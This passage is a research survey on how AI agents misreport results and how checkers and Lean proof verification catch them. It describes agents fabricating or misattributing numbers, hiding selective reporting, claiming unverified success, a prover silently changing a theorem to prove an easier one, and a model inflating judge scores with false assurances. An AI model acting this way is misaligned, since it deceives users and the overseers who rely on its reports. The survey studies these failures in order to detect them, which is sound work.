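The studies also count different things. Yang and colleagues counted reports with at least one unfaithful claim, and the reports they used to test a detector contained almost six checkable claims each. If 5% of claims were false and the errors were independent, the share of six-claim reports with at least one false claim would be

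1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

A rate of 5% per claim can therefore become 26% per report even if the agents are equally honest. The increase is smaller in practice because false claims tend to cluster in the same reports.

### Experimental results in AI-written papers

Research agents, which run experiments and write papers about them, have a worse record. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), the 2025 benchmark MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of its coding-agent tasks. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three frontier agents across 13 areas of computer science. It found that their main weakness was experimental rigour, and it also found fabricated results.

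*Into the Unknown* asked nine agents to write follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific papers. A language model judged whether each submission accurately described the underlying work, and only 21 of the 135 passed. The best agent had 11 of its 15 papers pass, and six agents had none. A paper failed if it missed even one of the integrity criteria that counted. When other researchers regraded 30 papers with a different judge model and harness, twice as many passed.

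In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) also labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The submissions almost never failed the official judge's criteria for open cheating, such as writing values directly into the code. So these agents mostly attached real numbers to the wrong claims, much as the coding agent used the old version's health check as evidence for the new one.

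A number from the right experiment can also mislead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

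### Whether training contributes

Training may plausibly encourage overstated reports. If the reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests, an accurate report gets no extra reward. If a language model assigns the reward after reading the report, a confident false report may receive more than an honest one. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learning to simulate the output of an agent's tools began adding assurances of success to that output. This raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate.

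There is less direct evidence, and none of the findings below isolates the effect of training a model to use tools. Gurram cites *The Reasoning Trap* by Yin and colleagues, which found that models with enhanced reasoning hallucinate tools more often. But in Gurram's own experiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reported results without tool output in 8% of runs, less often than 8 of the other 12 models. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues, which found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems in coding sessions. That share could rise simply because agents now make fewer mistakes of other kinds.

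### Checking reports against the record

Searching an agent's result files for a reported number is a simple check that rarely catches misattributed numbers, because those numbers are in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepted 87% to 95% of them.

Their own checker also tests whether a number belongs to the result that the paper describes:

1. It takes each number in the paper together with the words around it. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption.
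2. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to the same number.
3. It scores how well the words around the claim match the label of each stored value.
4. It repeats the search for ten slightly different numbers, used as decoys, and certifies the claim only if the real number scores higher than all of them and reaches a minimum score.

If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words in the stored value's label and location, the score is

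score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

where the bars denote the number of words in a set. The score rises with the number of shared words and falls when either set contains many words that the other lacks.

One paper, for example, gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The result files contained 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The match scored 0.38, well above the minimum of 0.12, and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000 for one model. That number appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

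The checker certified 85 claims, of which 78 (92%) were traceable to the right result. But these were only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a claim rather than evidence that it is false. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognized more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones as the checker did. Neither method would catch the selective reporting in InnovationEval, where the reported numbers were real.

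Most claims in a coding report can't be checked by looking up a number. To check these, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the session's records. They prompted the model to look for the four categories of error in the table above. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

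FaithDetector had a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over faithful and unfaithful claims. The published rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 test claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector found about 420 of them with about 40 false alarms, while the baseline found about 290 with about 80. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected this mismatch and the baseline did not.

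A gap this large suggests that a model has to go through the claims one by one even when it has the right records. The comparison can't separate the effect of the four categories from that of the more structured procedure. The test reports also came from the same collection of sessions that the researchers used to develop the categories, so performance elsewhere could be lower. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

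Agents could also write reports that are easier to check. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents state, for each claim of success, which version it concerns, under what conditions they checked it, which record supports it and what remains unchecked. One agent tested a plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for the real service, then assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the next attempt. An accurate report would have described the limited test and added that the agent had not yet tried the plugin with the real service.

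A harness could copy test results directly into the report so that the model never types them. This would prevent the model from inventing a count of passing tests, but the model could still attach a real count to the wrong version of the code.

### Declining to answer

The harness can also withhold suspect answers. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer after a second tool error, or when the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool output. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, as scored by simple text comparison.

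Most of that improvement came from answering less often. If a harness withheld the same share of answers at random, the share of tasks with a wrong answer would be

55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%

The monitor's choices therefore accounted for only about 4 of the 23 points. Under the stricter validator, that advantage disappeared. Of the 186 answers the monitor withheld, 100 were wrong in a comparison run without the monitor, whereas a random selection would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall may be due to variation between runs, but the result provides no evidence that the monitor could identify wrong answers.

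The monitor was also poorly suited to the failures described above. Calls with an altered argument caused no error, so it withheld answers about as often on tasks with an altered argument as on the same tasks without one. Preventing the errors that triggered the monitor was more useful. The original prompt did not tell the models how to format the tools' arguments, so many calls failed. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

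## Proof checking inside the reasoning loop

An interpreter cannot check a claim about infinitely many cases by running them one at a time, so for these claims an agent can use a proof assistant such as Lean. The model writes a statement and a proof, and the harness runs Lean on them and adds any error messages to the context. This check is harder to pass than a test, and its failures are harder to interpret.

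### How a model works with Lean

Here is a complete Lean proof that "A and B" implies "B and A":

```
example (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It assumes that A and B both hold, names this assumption `h`, and gives the claim, `B ∧ A`, just before the `:=`. The tactic `constructor` splits the claim into two goals, B and A. The right half of `h` proves B and the left half proves A.

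Suppose the model gets the halves the wrong way round:

```
  constructor
  · exact h.left
  · exact h.right
```

Lean rejects both lines. On the first, it reports that `h.left` has type A where the goal needs type B, which is enough information for the model to swap the two lines. If the model had stopped after proving B, Lean would have reported A as an unsolved goal. The model can also write `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof, with a warning. Harnesses usually allow `sorry` in drafts and reject it in finished work.

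Writing Lean is a separate skill from doing mathematics. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 30 olympiad-style problems already stated in Lean. It proved six with 128 separate attempts at each problem, and still only six when it was also given a correct proof in ordinary language to translate. It proved 11 when it instead made a single attempt at each problem and revised it up to 20 times using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model trained specially to write Lean proofs, proved three with separate attempts and two with revisions. As with the untrained models in *RLEF*, error messages help only a model that can act on them.

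### From a question to a checked proof

In these tests, people had written the Lean statements. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, built a system that starts from a question in ordinary language and has to produce the answer, the statement and the proof:

1. The reasoner, a language model, writes a solution in ordinary language and commits to an answer.
2. The formaliser, a second model, translates the question and the proposed answer into a Lean statement. If Lean cannot parse the statement or make sense of its types, the formaliser tries again.
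3. The statement judge compares the Lean statement with the question and the proposed answer. It rejects a statement that drops a condition or changes a number, for example.
4. The prover writes a Lean proof, using the reasoner's solution as a plan.
5. Lean's kernel checks the proof. A wrapper program also rejects the proof if the prover has altered the statement, added an axiom or used `sorry`.
6. If the check fails, the error judge decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault. A Lean error goes back to the prover with the error message. A mathematical error goes back to the reasoner, which solves the problem again.

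Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the original question. The answer is therefore no more reliable than the judge that checks the match. In one test without that judge, nearly half of the answers whose proofs passed the kernel were wrong.

In one published example, the problem is to count the ways to rearrange six objects so that repeating the rearrangement six times puts every object back in its place. The reasoner misread six repetitions as seven and answered 1, because only the rearrangement that moves nothing works for seven. The formaliser worked from the original problem and wrote the false statement that the count for six repetitions is 1. The statement judge correctly accepted this statement, because it checks the translation and not the answer.

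The prover then changed the six in the statement to a seven and proved that instead, although its instructions were to copy the statement exactly and not to repair false mathematics. The altered theorem was true and the proof looked sound, but the theorem no longer matched the original statement, so it could not pass the check. The error judge attributed the failure to the mathematics and sent the problem back to the reasoner. This time the reasoner counted the rearrangements by type and got 396, and the prover proved the new statement.

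If the prover had instead misnamed a lemma or confused a whole number with a real one, the error judge should have classified the failure as a Lean error. The prover would then have repaired its code while the reasoning, answer and statement stayed fixed. The error judge can misclassify errors because it is also a language model. Its instructions are to assume a Lean error when the evidence is unclear and to count a changed theorem as a Lean error. In the example, it had to notice that the reasoning was wrong as well.

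If an agent sends the prover a false statement, the prover can waste a lot of work looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Agents that work only in ordinary language also waste work in a similar way. *ProofCouncil* (2026) tested one such agent on 33 problems and found that the agent often got stuck patching one flaw without getting closer to a complete proof.

Leang and colleagues traced 14 mathematical errors by K2-Horizon-7B, their smallest reasoner, on one set of 30 problems. Four came from misreading the question, as when the model solved a problem for N = 1,000 instead of N = 10,000. Four were unsupported steps, and three were mistakes in arithmetic, algebra or counting. MAGENTA's formaliser reads the question afresh, so MAGENTA can catch a misreading that an interpreter would miss.

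### How much the loop improves accuracy

Leang and colleagues tested MAGENTA on 93 problems from three high-school competitions held in 2025 and 2026. They did not give the system the reference answers. The table gives the number of problems each model solved.

| Reasoner | Alone, one attempt | With MAGENTA |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-7B | 69 | 93 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 79 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 93 |
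| Qwen3.8-27B | 85 | 93 |

MAGENTA raised the share of the 93 problems solved by K2-Horizon-7B, a small open-weight model, from 74.2% to 100%, and the share solved by GPT-5.6 Sol from about 85% to 100%. But the models alone had one attempt at each problem, while MAGENTA allowed up to 32 solutions and up to 4,096 proof attempts for each accepted statement. Claude Opus 5 solved 92 of the 93 without Lean, with one attempt at each, so the strongest models had little room to improve on these problems.

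A fairer comparison is with a version that discards the error messages and samples a new answer each time. With K2-Horizon-7B, resampling solved 29 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, and guided repair solved all 30. On the six much harder problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), resampling produced a verified solution to one, and guided repair produced verified solutions to all six.

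Resampling made between 8 and 16 attempts at each IMO problem. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 16 attempts would succeed at least once 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). Resampling failed on five of the six problems, which suggests that the chance was well below 10% on most of them and that more resampling would probably have been an inefficient way to solve them. Guided repair needed an average of 5.7 rounds of new mathematics, plus an unstated number of repairs to the Lean code, so it may have used more computation than resampling did.

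On the IMO problems, the written solution sometimes did not match the Lean proof, even after the kernel had accepted the proof. The researchers added a final judge, also a language model, to compare the two. Most readers will read the written solution, which the kernel does not check.

The models might also have seen some of these problems in training. To test for this, Leang and colleagues had another model rephrase the 30 AIME 2026 problems without changing the answers. Without MAGENTA, K2-Horizon-7B fell from 24 correct answers to 21, and K2-Horizon-375B from 27 to 26, but both still solved all 30 with it. But a model that had memorized an answer might still recognize the rephrased problem. The researchers acknowledge that changing the numbers, and so the answers, would be a stronger test.

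### Checking individual steps

A solution can reach the right answer through a false step, and an early false step can invalidate everything after it. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks finished solutions one step at a time. For example, if a step rewrites an inequality, the old inequality becomes the assumption of a Lean statement and the new one becomes the goal. A prover then has up to 16 attempts to prove the statement.

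Safe assigns each reasoning step one of four states: it needs no check, it has no usable Lean statement, it has a proof, or it has a statement but no proof. A small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score for the whole solution. An unproved step can lower the score but does not rule the solution out. Safe combines this score with one from a process reward model, a language model trained to rate reasoning steps, and uses the result to pick the best of five solutions.

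Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 49.1% of problems in the MATH-500 benchmark in one attempt. Choosing among five solutions raised this to 58.1% with the best reward model alone and to 60.0% with Safe, which uses Lean to check steps. Most of the gain therefore came without Lean. Checking a step with Lean also took four to eight times as many model calls as rating it.

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks steps while the model is still reasoning. The model selects the steps it considers critical and submits them to a formaliser. A prover then tries to prove both the step and its negation. For example, it can disprove the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime by using n = 40 as a counterexample. The system can then report that the claim is false, which a failed proof alone would not justify.

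If the prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, Hermes reports that verification failed. The model can then continue with caution, check the step itself or try another approach. Proved steps go into a memory and become assumptions in later checks.

DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 15 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems in one attempt, 18 by a majority vote of five attempts, and 21 in one attempt with Hermes. Each problem had a limit of 8,192 tokens, compared with at least 64,000 for each solution in MAGENTA, which partly explains the lower scores.

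Hermes found proofs for 76% of the steps it formalised on these problems, and reviewers judged about 80% of the translations faithful. The model submitted an average of 10.4 steps per problem. If translation errors were independent, all the translations in a ten-step solution would be faithful only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The score rose anyway, so many of the mistranslations must have been harmless, but proving the logged steps does not prove the whole solution.

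*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tested skipping the formaliser during training and having the model write a full Lean proof of its own reasoning. The proofs earned their reward in only 13.77% of cases on one set of logic problems and 4.35% on a harder one. Most of the proofs that Lean accepted were a single automatic command with little connection to the reasoning they were supposed to check.

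### Choosing among candidate answers

Lean can also be used to choose among several answers from the same model. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, trained a prover that receives all the candidates at once and writes a proof for any it can establish. It matched the accuracy of proving each candidate separately, using about 16,400 tokens per problem instead of 104,700. If no proof passes after eight attempts, the system falls back on a majority vote.

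With answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, the vote alone was right on 52.9% of 630 problems, and the combined system was right on 59.8%. Lean had confirmed the right answer in only 40.5% of cases, so nearly a third of the combined system's correct answers came from the vote, without a proof. A user would need to know whether Lean had confirmed the answer they received.

*Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026) type-checks formal statements instead of trying to prove them. The system formalises one candidate answer, then edits the answer in that statement to create statements for the other candidates. Among the candidates whose statements type-check, it picks the one the model ranked highest. The method cuts the number of formaliser calls about fivefold. But type-checking only shows that a statement is well-formed, so a false statement such as "2 + 2 = 5" also passes.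 Feng and Shi say the method does not guarantee a correct answer. They chose it because single proof attempts succeeded too rarely to be useful.

### What a missing proof shows

A proof attempt can fail because the claim is false, the Lean statement is malformed, the library lacks a needed fact, or time ran out. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an unproved answer as unresolved instead of wrong, even when Lean has proved some other answer.

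Suppose a model attempts a problem 32 times and answers 129 in 26 attempts and 130 in two. If Lean proves the statement for 130 but not the one for 129, choosing 130 would be rash, because the statement for 130 may not capture the problem and the one for 129 may just be hard to prove. Bourigault and colleagues measure this with proved coverage, the share of sampled solutions whose answer has a proof, which here is only 2/32, or about 6%.

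On 378 problems from MATH-500, the proved answer was right 96% of the time when coverage was at least 75%, and 20% of the time when coverage was below 25%. The 20% figure comes from only about ten problems, because Lean proved nothing for most low-coverage problems.

Their system, CovCal, accepts a proved answer only if coverage and two related measures exceed set thresholds, and otherwise abstains. It picks thresholds that should keep the error rate among accepted answers below 15%, with 95% confidence. This requires enough accepted answers to test. If all m accepted answers in a test sample are right, the upper limit on the true error rate is

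1 − α^(1/m)

where α is the allowed chance that the limit is wrong. The more cautious version of CovCal compares 125 combinations of thresholds, so it divides the 5% among them and sets α = 0.0004. To bring the limit below 15%, it then needs at least 49 accepted answers without a single error. The test sample had 151 problems. With the first formaliser they tried, Lean proved an answer for only 28% of problems, or about 42 of 151. Even a perfect record would not have been enough, and CovCal abstained on every problem in all 20 random splits of the data.

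A formaliser specialized for Lean raised the share of problems with a proof to 79%. The cautious version then found usable thresholds in 17 of the 20 splits and accepted about 48% of problems, with 98% of the accepted answers correct. However, a rule based only on the model's own confidence, without Lean, accepted 89% of problems with 97% correct. For problems this easy, agreement between samples is a guide that needs less computation. Lean is more useful where a model makes the same mistake repeatedly, since agreement would then be misleading.

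### Planning in words and proving in Lean

Longer proofs need a plan. LEAP first tries to prove the theorem directly. If that fails, it writes a plan in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean sketch, which proves the theorem from a few smaller lemmas. Each lemma has `sorry` in place of its proof. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas, and LEAP then tries to prove each lemma in the same way. It keeps proved lemmas for reuse and can return to an earlier point to try a different plan.

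An unproved lemma stays open, as does every theorem that depends on it. This is stricter than Hermes, where the model can continue past an unverified step. The stricter rule suits a user who needs a complete proof, but a user who only needs the answer might get nothing.

Lean can confirm that a plan is valid but not that it is useful. For example, a plan that derives a theorem from a lemma restating it is valid but makes no progress. LEAP therefore has a language model review each plan. With this reviewer, LEAP took two runs to solve one of the hardest problems in the study. Without it, all eight runs failed. In one of the failed runs, the agent repeatedly unfolded the definitions in a goal, folded them back and proposed the original goal as a new lemma.

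LEAP proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the median human score was 2 out of 120. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside LEAP, proved none of them in 128 direct attempts at each. Two other agent systems also proved all 12, so this ability does not depend on LEAP's design.

### How often informal proofs are wrong

Most AI-written proofs are still in ordinary language, and a fluent proof with one false step can look much like a correct one. The First Proof project measures how often current systems get research-level proofs right. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (February 2026) posed ten questions that had come up in their own research and whose answers they had not published. This first round was an informal, ungraded experiment.

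*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a more formal test that ran from March to June 2026. Mathematicians refereed four AI systems' answers to ten new problems and gave grades ranging from flawless to rejected, according to Harvard FAS. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got six or seven problems basically right.

A stricter standard gives a lower success rate. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 of the refereed proofs to test an automatic checker and counted 13 as flawed, after leaving out a system that had made many errors. Some of those flaws were probably small enough to fix in a revision. The 16 proofs are only some of those the systems submitted, so 13 in 16 is not a general error rate. The grades measure correctness, not how confidently the systems presented their proofs.

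Newer models still produce errors that get past review. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that uses language models to referee papers. OSVerify examined eleven OpenAI preprints on major open problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

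In another of its cases, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a 2022 conjecture and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro revised the proof, and the new version passed three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Several clean reviews by language models are therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct, and a clean report from OSVerify is not conclusive either.

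Many errors are easy to fix once someone has found them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 errors in AI-written proofs across three runs, and the AI produced an acceptable proof in all 26 cases when it tried again. The experts also cleared three proofs that an AI judge had wrongly marked as faulty. The main difficulty was therefore finding the errors, which a proof checker does well.

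There is much less evidence on whether models will try to prove false statements. The MAGENTA prover that changed a six to a seven wrote a proof of a different statement without reporting that its target was false, and only the check exposed the switch. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests how the same failure could go unnoticed in an informal proof, where a changed claim may be hard to spot.

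### What a formal proof adds and costs

Refereeing a long proof can take years. Kung and colleagues give the example of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, the referees were "99% certain" that it was correct, and a formal proof took about another decade. Agents now do some of this work much faster. LEAP, for example, formalised one key part of a recent solution to Donald Knuth's problem about cycles in a network. That part takes about 20 pages of intricate cases in ordinary language and more than 5,000 lines in Lean. Humans still need to check the rest of the argument.

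LEAP also produced Lean proofs for nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which an earlier AI system, AlphaProof Nexus, had solved. LEAP received the formal statements but no proofs. Nobody has to referee the AI's reasoning in results like these. A reader can concentrate on whether the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, matches the problem. For the OpenAI preprints, a complete formal proof would have ruled out a false step in the main argument, though not mistakes in the surrounding text.

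The amount of computation needed varies widely. LEAP's 12 Putnam proofs took 822 minutes and about 28 million tokens, an average of a little over an hour and 2.3 million tokens per proof, though one problem took 10 million tokens. In MAGENTA, the prover Leanstral made about 300 internal calls on a typical AIME 2026 problem and up to 3,000 on the hardest.

Formalising the statement can also take many model calls. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an acceptable statement on its first call for about 66% of those problems and needed at most six calls for the rest. Goedel, an open-weight formaliser, succeeded on its first call for 42% and needed about 120 calls to cover them all. Only about 22% of Goedel's statements passed both Lean and the statement judge. With a limit of six calls, Goedel would have covered about 68% of the problems, leaving the rest unchecked even if the reasoning was sound.

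Coverage also depends on the branch of mathematics. On 60 olympiad-style problems, LEAP proved all 30 in algebra and number theory but only 2 of the 14 in geometry. Part of the reason may be that Mathlib, Lean's library of existing results, contains less geometry. Ospanov and colleagues cite counts of more than 56,000 entries for algebra and about 5,800 for geometry. An agent may therefore have to prove supporting facts for geometry that it could look up for algebra. If it runs out of time doing so, the attempt gives no evidence about whether its claim is true.

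## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

In an agent, a language model usually translates the original claim into a formal statement and also writes the proof. Researchers call this translation autoformalisation, and they call the formal statement faithful if it means the same as the original claim.

Lean's kernel checks the proof but not whether the formal statement matches what the user meant, so an agent can still confabulate in the statement. An agent that cannot prove what the user asked can prove something easier and report that Lean has verified the answer. The log then contains a valid proof that does not support the claim in the report.

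### Four ways to prove the wrong thing

With its mathematical library loaded, Lean accepts each of these lines:

```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by decide
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
example (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x > 2) (h₂ : x < 1) : x = 100 := by linarith
example : (2 : ℝ) ^ 2 = 4 := by norm_num
```

| Source of the error | Intended meaning | What Lean proved |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction on natural numbers | 2 − 3 is −1. | 2 − 3 is 0, because natural numbers stop at 0. |
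| Division by zero | 1/x is never 0. | 1/x is 0 for some x, because Lean sets 1/0 to 0. |
| Contradictory hypotheses | x lies between 1 and 2, so it cannot be 100. | x is 100, because the translation swapped the bounds. No number satisfies both conditions, so any conclusion follows. |
| A dropped part of the question | The solutions of x² = 4 are 2 and −2, and there are no others. | 2 is a solution. |

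The results for subtraction and division come from a convention. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type, so the library returns 0 where there is no proper answer. This does not make Lean inconsistent. Experienced users add a condition such as x ≠ 0, or use integers instead of natural numbers. A translation that leaves out these precautions can still look right to anyone who reads the symbols in their usual sense.

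*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports errors of these kinds in published problem collections used to test AI provers. One problem compares the numbers of the form a² + 1 with those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The first set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. The second set contains all of these and also 1, so it strictly contains the first. The Lean version asserts this, but it uses natural-number subtraction, which makes b² − 4b equal 0 rather than a negative number when b is 1, 2 or 3. The second set then begins 5, 10, 17 and no longer contains 2. The formal statement is therefore false, and no prover can prove it.

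Another problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The translator wrote that no natural number below N is a period. But 0 is a natural number, and it always counts as a period because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word could therefore satisfy the hypotheses, so the theorem had a trivial proof. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

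A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the side lengths of a triangle, and for the cases in which equality holds. Several Lean versions include only the inequality, so a prover can solve them without finding the equality cases.

### Faulty statements in published benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,300 entries in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings, such as a division where the checker could not show that the denominator was nonzero, and many warnings are harmless. For 398 findings, the checks produced a machine-checked certificate of a defect.

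Neither number is an error rate, because several versions are copies or subsets of the same benchmark, so one faulty statement can count more than once. Half of the 398 certified defects were axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom lets a prover cite a claim instead of proving it, which is a serious fault but not a mistranslation. Another 79 findings were counterexamples, which show that the formal statement is false.

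Correcting the statements can move a prover's score in either direction. The researchers repaired 20 problems with certified defects that had made them unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the 20 before the repairs, and afterward they solved 3 and 2 respectively. On another benchmark, ProofNet, many of the faulty statements were weaker than the original problems, and the provers' scores fell after people corrected the statements. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so an unchanged overall score does not show that its statements are sound.

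The quality of these collections varies widely. *Ground False* reports that between 4.8% and 60.0% of the reference statements in six benchmarks were unfaithful. *ProofGate* rechecked 635 proofs by two AI provers, and the kernel accepted all of them. However, a program that compares the meaning of texts flagged 15.2% of the items in one of the benchmarks as mismatched with their original problems, close to the rate experts had found.

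### Why Lean's error messages are not enough

An agent has to translate new claims as it works. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested such translation on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled in Lean, meaning it was well-formed, and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. This rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers in 91.5% of a random sample of 59 cases.

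The table shows how a GPT-5.2 agent performed with different tools.

| Tools | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Error messages and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
| Error messages, search and drafts from a specialised translator | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Error messages nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but they also increased the number of well-formed, rejected translations from 9 to 76. When Lean reports a wrong type or a missing name, the agent can fix the error in a way that changes the meaning. Letting the agent look up definitions in Lean's library and search the web reduced the number of rejected translations to 57, probably because it had to guess less.

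Human reviewers examined all 67 rejected statements from the agent that had every tool and confirmed errors in 54, so at least 27% of its 198 compiled statements were wrong. One original statement says that a nonempty set of square matrices, closed under multiplication and inverses, contains the identity matrix. It implicitly assumes that the matrices have inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the translated conditions but does not contain the identity.

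Another error changed what a condition applied to. The textbook required a function to turn every closed path into one that can shrink to a point. The Lean version required only that, for every closed path, some shrinkable path exists. A path that never moves is shrinkable, so every function met the condition.

When the agent had access to error messages, the rule accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably take more steps, so the extra steps may not cause the errors. A harness could still use the number of steps to decide which statements a person should read.

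### False steps that become true

A translator can also correct a mistake that the check should catch. Suppose an agent writes that a > b and b > c imply c > a. If the translator writes the correct conclusion, a > c, Lean proves it and the agent's false step appears to pass.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, call this silent correction. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct, and had GPT-5.2 alter each step slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover then tried to prove or disprove each translation. If the prover proves the translation of an altered step, the translator has changed the step's meaning, provided that the alteration made the step false. Three language models judged that the alteration did so in 97.8% of cases.

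One step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and arrives at 45. Kimina, a translation model, correctly made x a real number when it translated this step. When the researchers changed 45 to 51, Kimina declared x to be a natural number instead. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was impossible, and any value, including 51, could be proved from it.

All four specialised translation models often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel handled correct steps best, but it also silently corrected false ones most often on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training translators to produce statements with correct proofs. That training is useful for building a library of theorems, but it undermines systems such as Safe and Hermes,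 which translate a model's reasoning step by step to find its mistakes.

The test probably underestimates the problem. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the case does not count as a silent correction. The test also misses translations that change a step's meaning but not its truth value. For example, a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

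### Review by a language model

Many systems, including MAGENTA, ask another language model to compare the translation with the original. Leang and colleagues measured the effect of MAGENTA's statement judge by running the system on the 30 AIME 2026 problems with and without it. The version without the judge accepted the first translation that Lean could compile. Both versions ran in a cheaper batched mode.

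| | With the judge | Without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a verified proof | 19 (63.3%) | 11 (36.7%) |
| Verified proofs with the right answer | 19 | 6 |
| Verified proofs with a wrong answer | 0 | 5 (45.5%) |

In three of the five wrong cases, the formal statement was a weaker substitute for the problem or had the proposed answer built into it. The fourth omitted an essential part of the question, and the fifth mistranslated the geometry. None had contradictory hypotheses, so a check for contradictions would not have caught any of them.

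These samples are so small that the 95% confidence interval for 5 wrong answers out of 11 is about 21% to 72%. With the judge, all 19 answers were right, but by the formula in the previous section, the upper limit on the true error rate is still about 15%. A right answer also doesn't guarantee a faithful statement, since a proof of an easier statement can contain the right number.

Removing the judge reduced the number of verified proofs, probably because many bad translations are false or very hard to prove, and without the judge the system had to use the first translation that compiled. With the judge, it could discard a bad translation and try again. The comparison therefore measures the value of these extra attempts as well as the judge's ability to recognise errors.

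In a separate count of Goedel's translations of the same problems, about two-thirds compiled in Lean, and the judge rejected about two-thirds of those. If most of the rejections were correct, the judge caught more bad translations than Lean did.

A judge can also reject too much. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for six types of error in 92 problems with known labels. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It was much better at noticing a missing condition than a formula whose meaning differed from the text. Such a reviewer is useful for choosing what a person should read, but a harness that rejected every statement it flagged would waste a lot of work.

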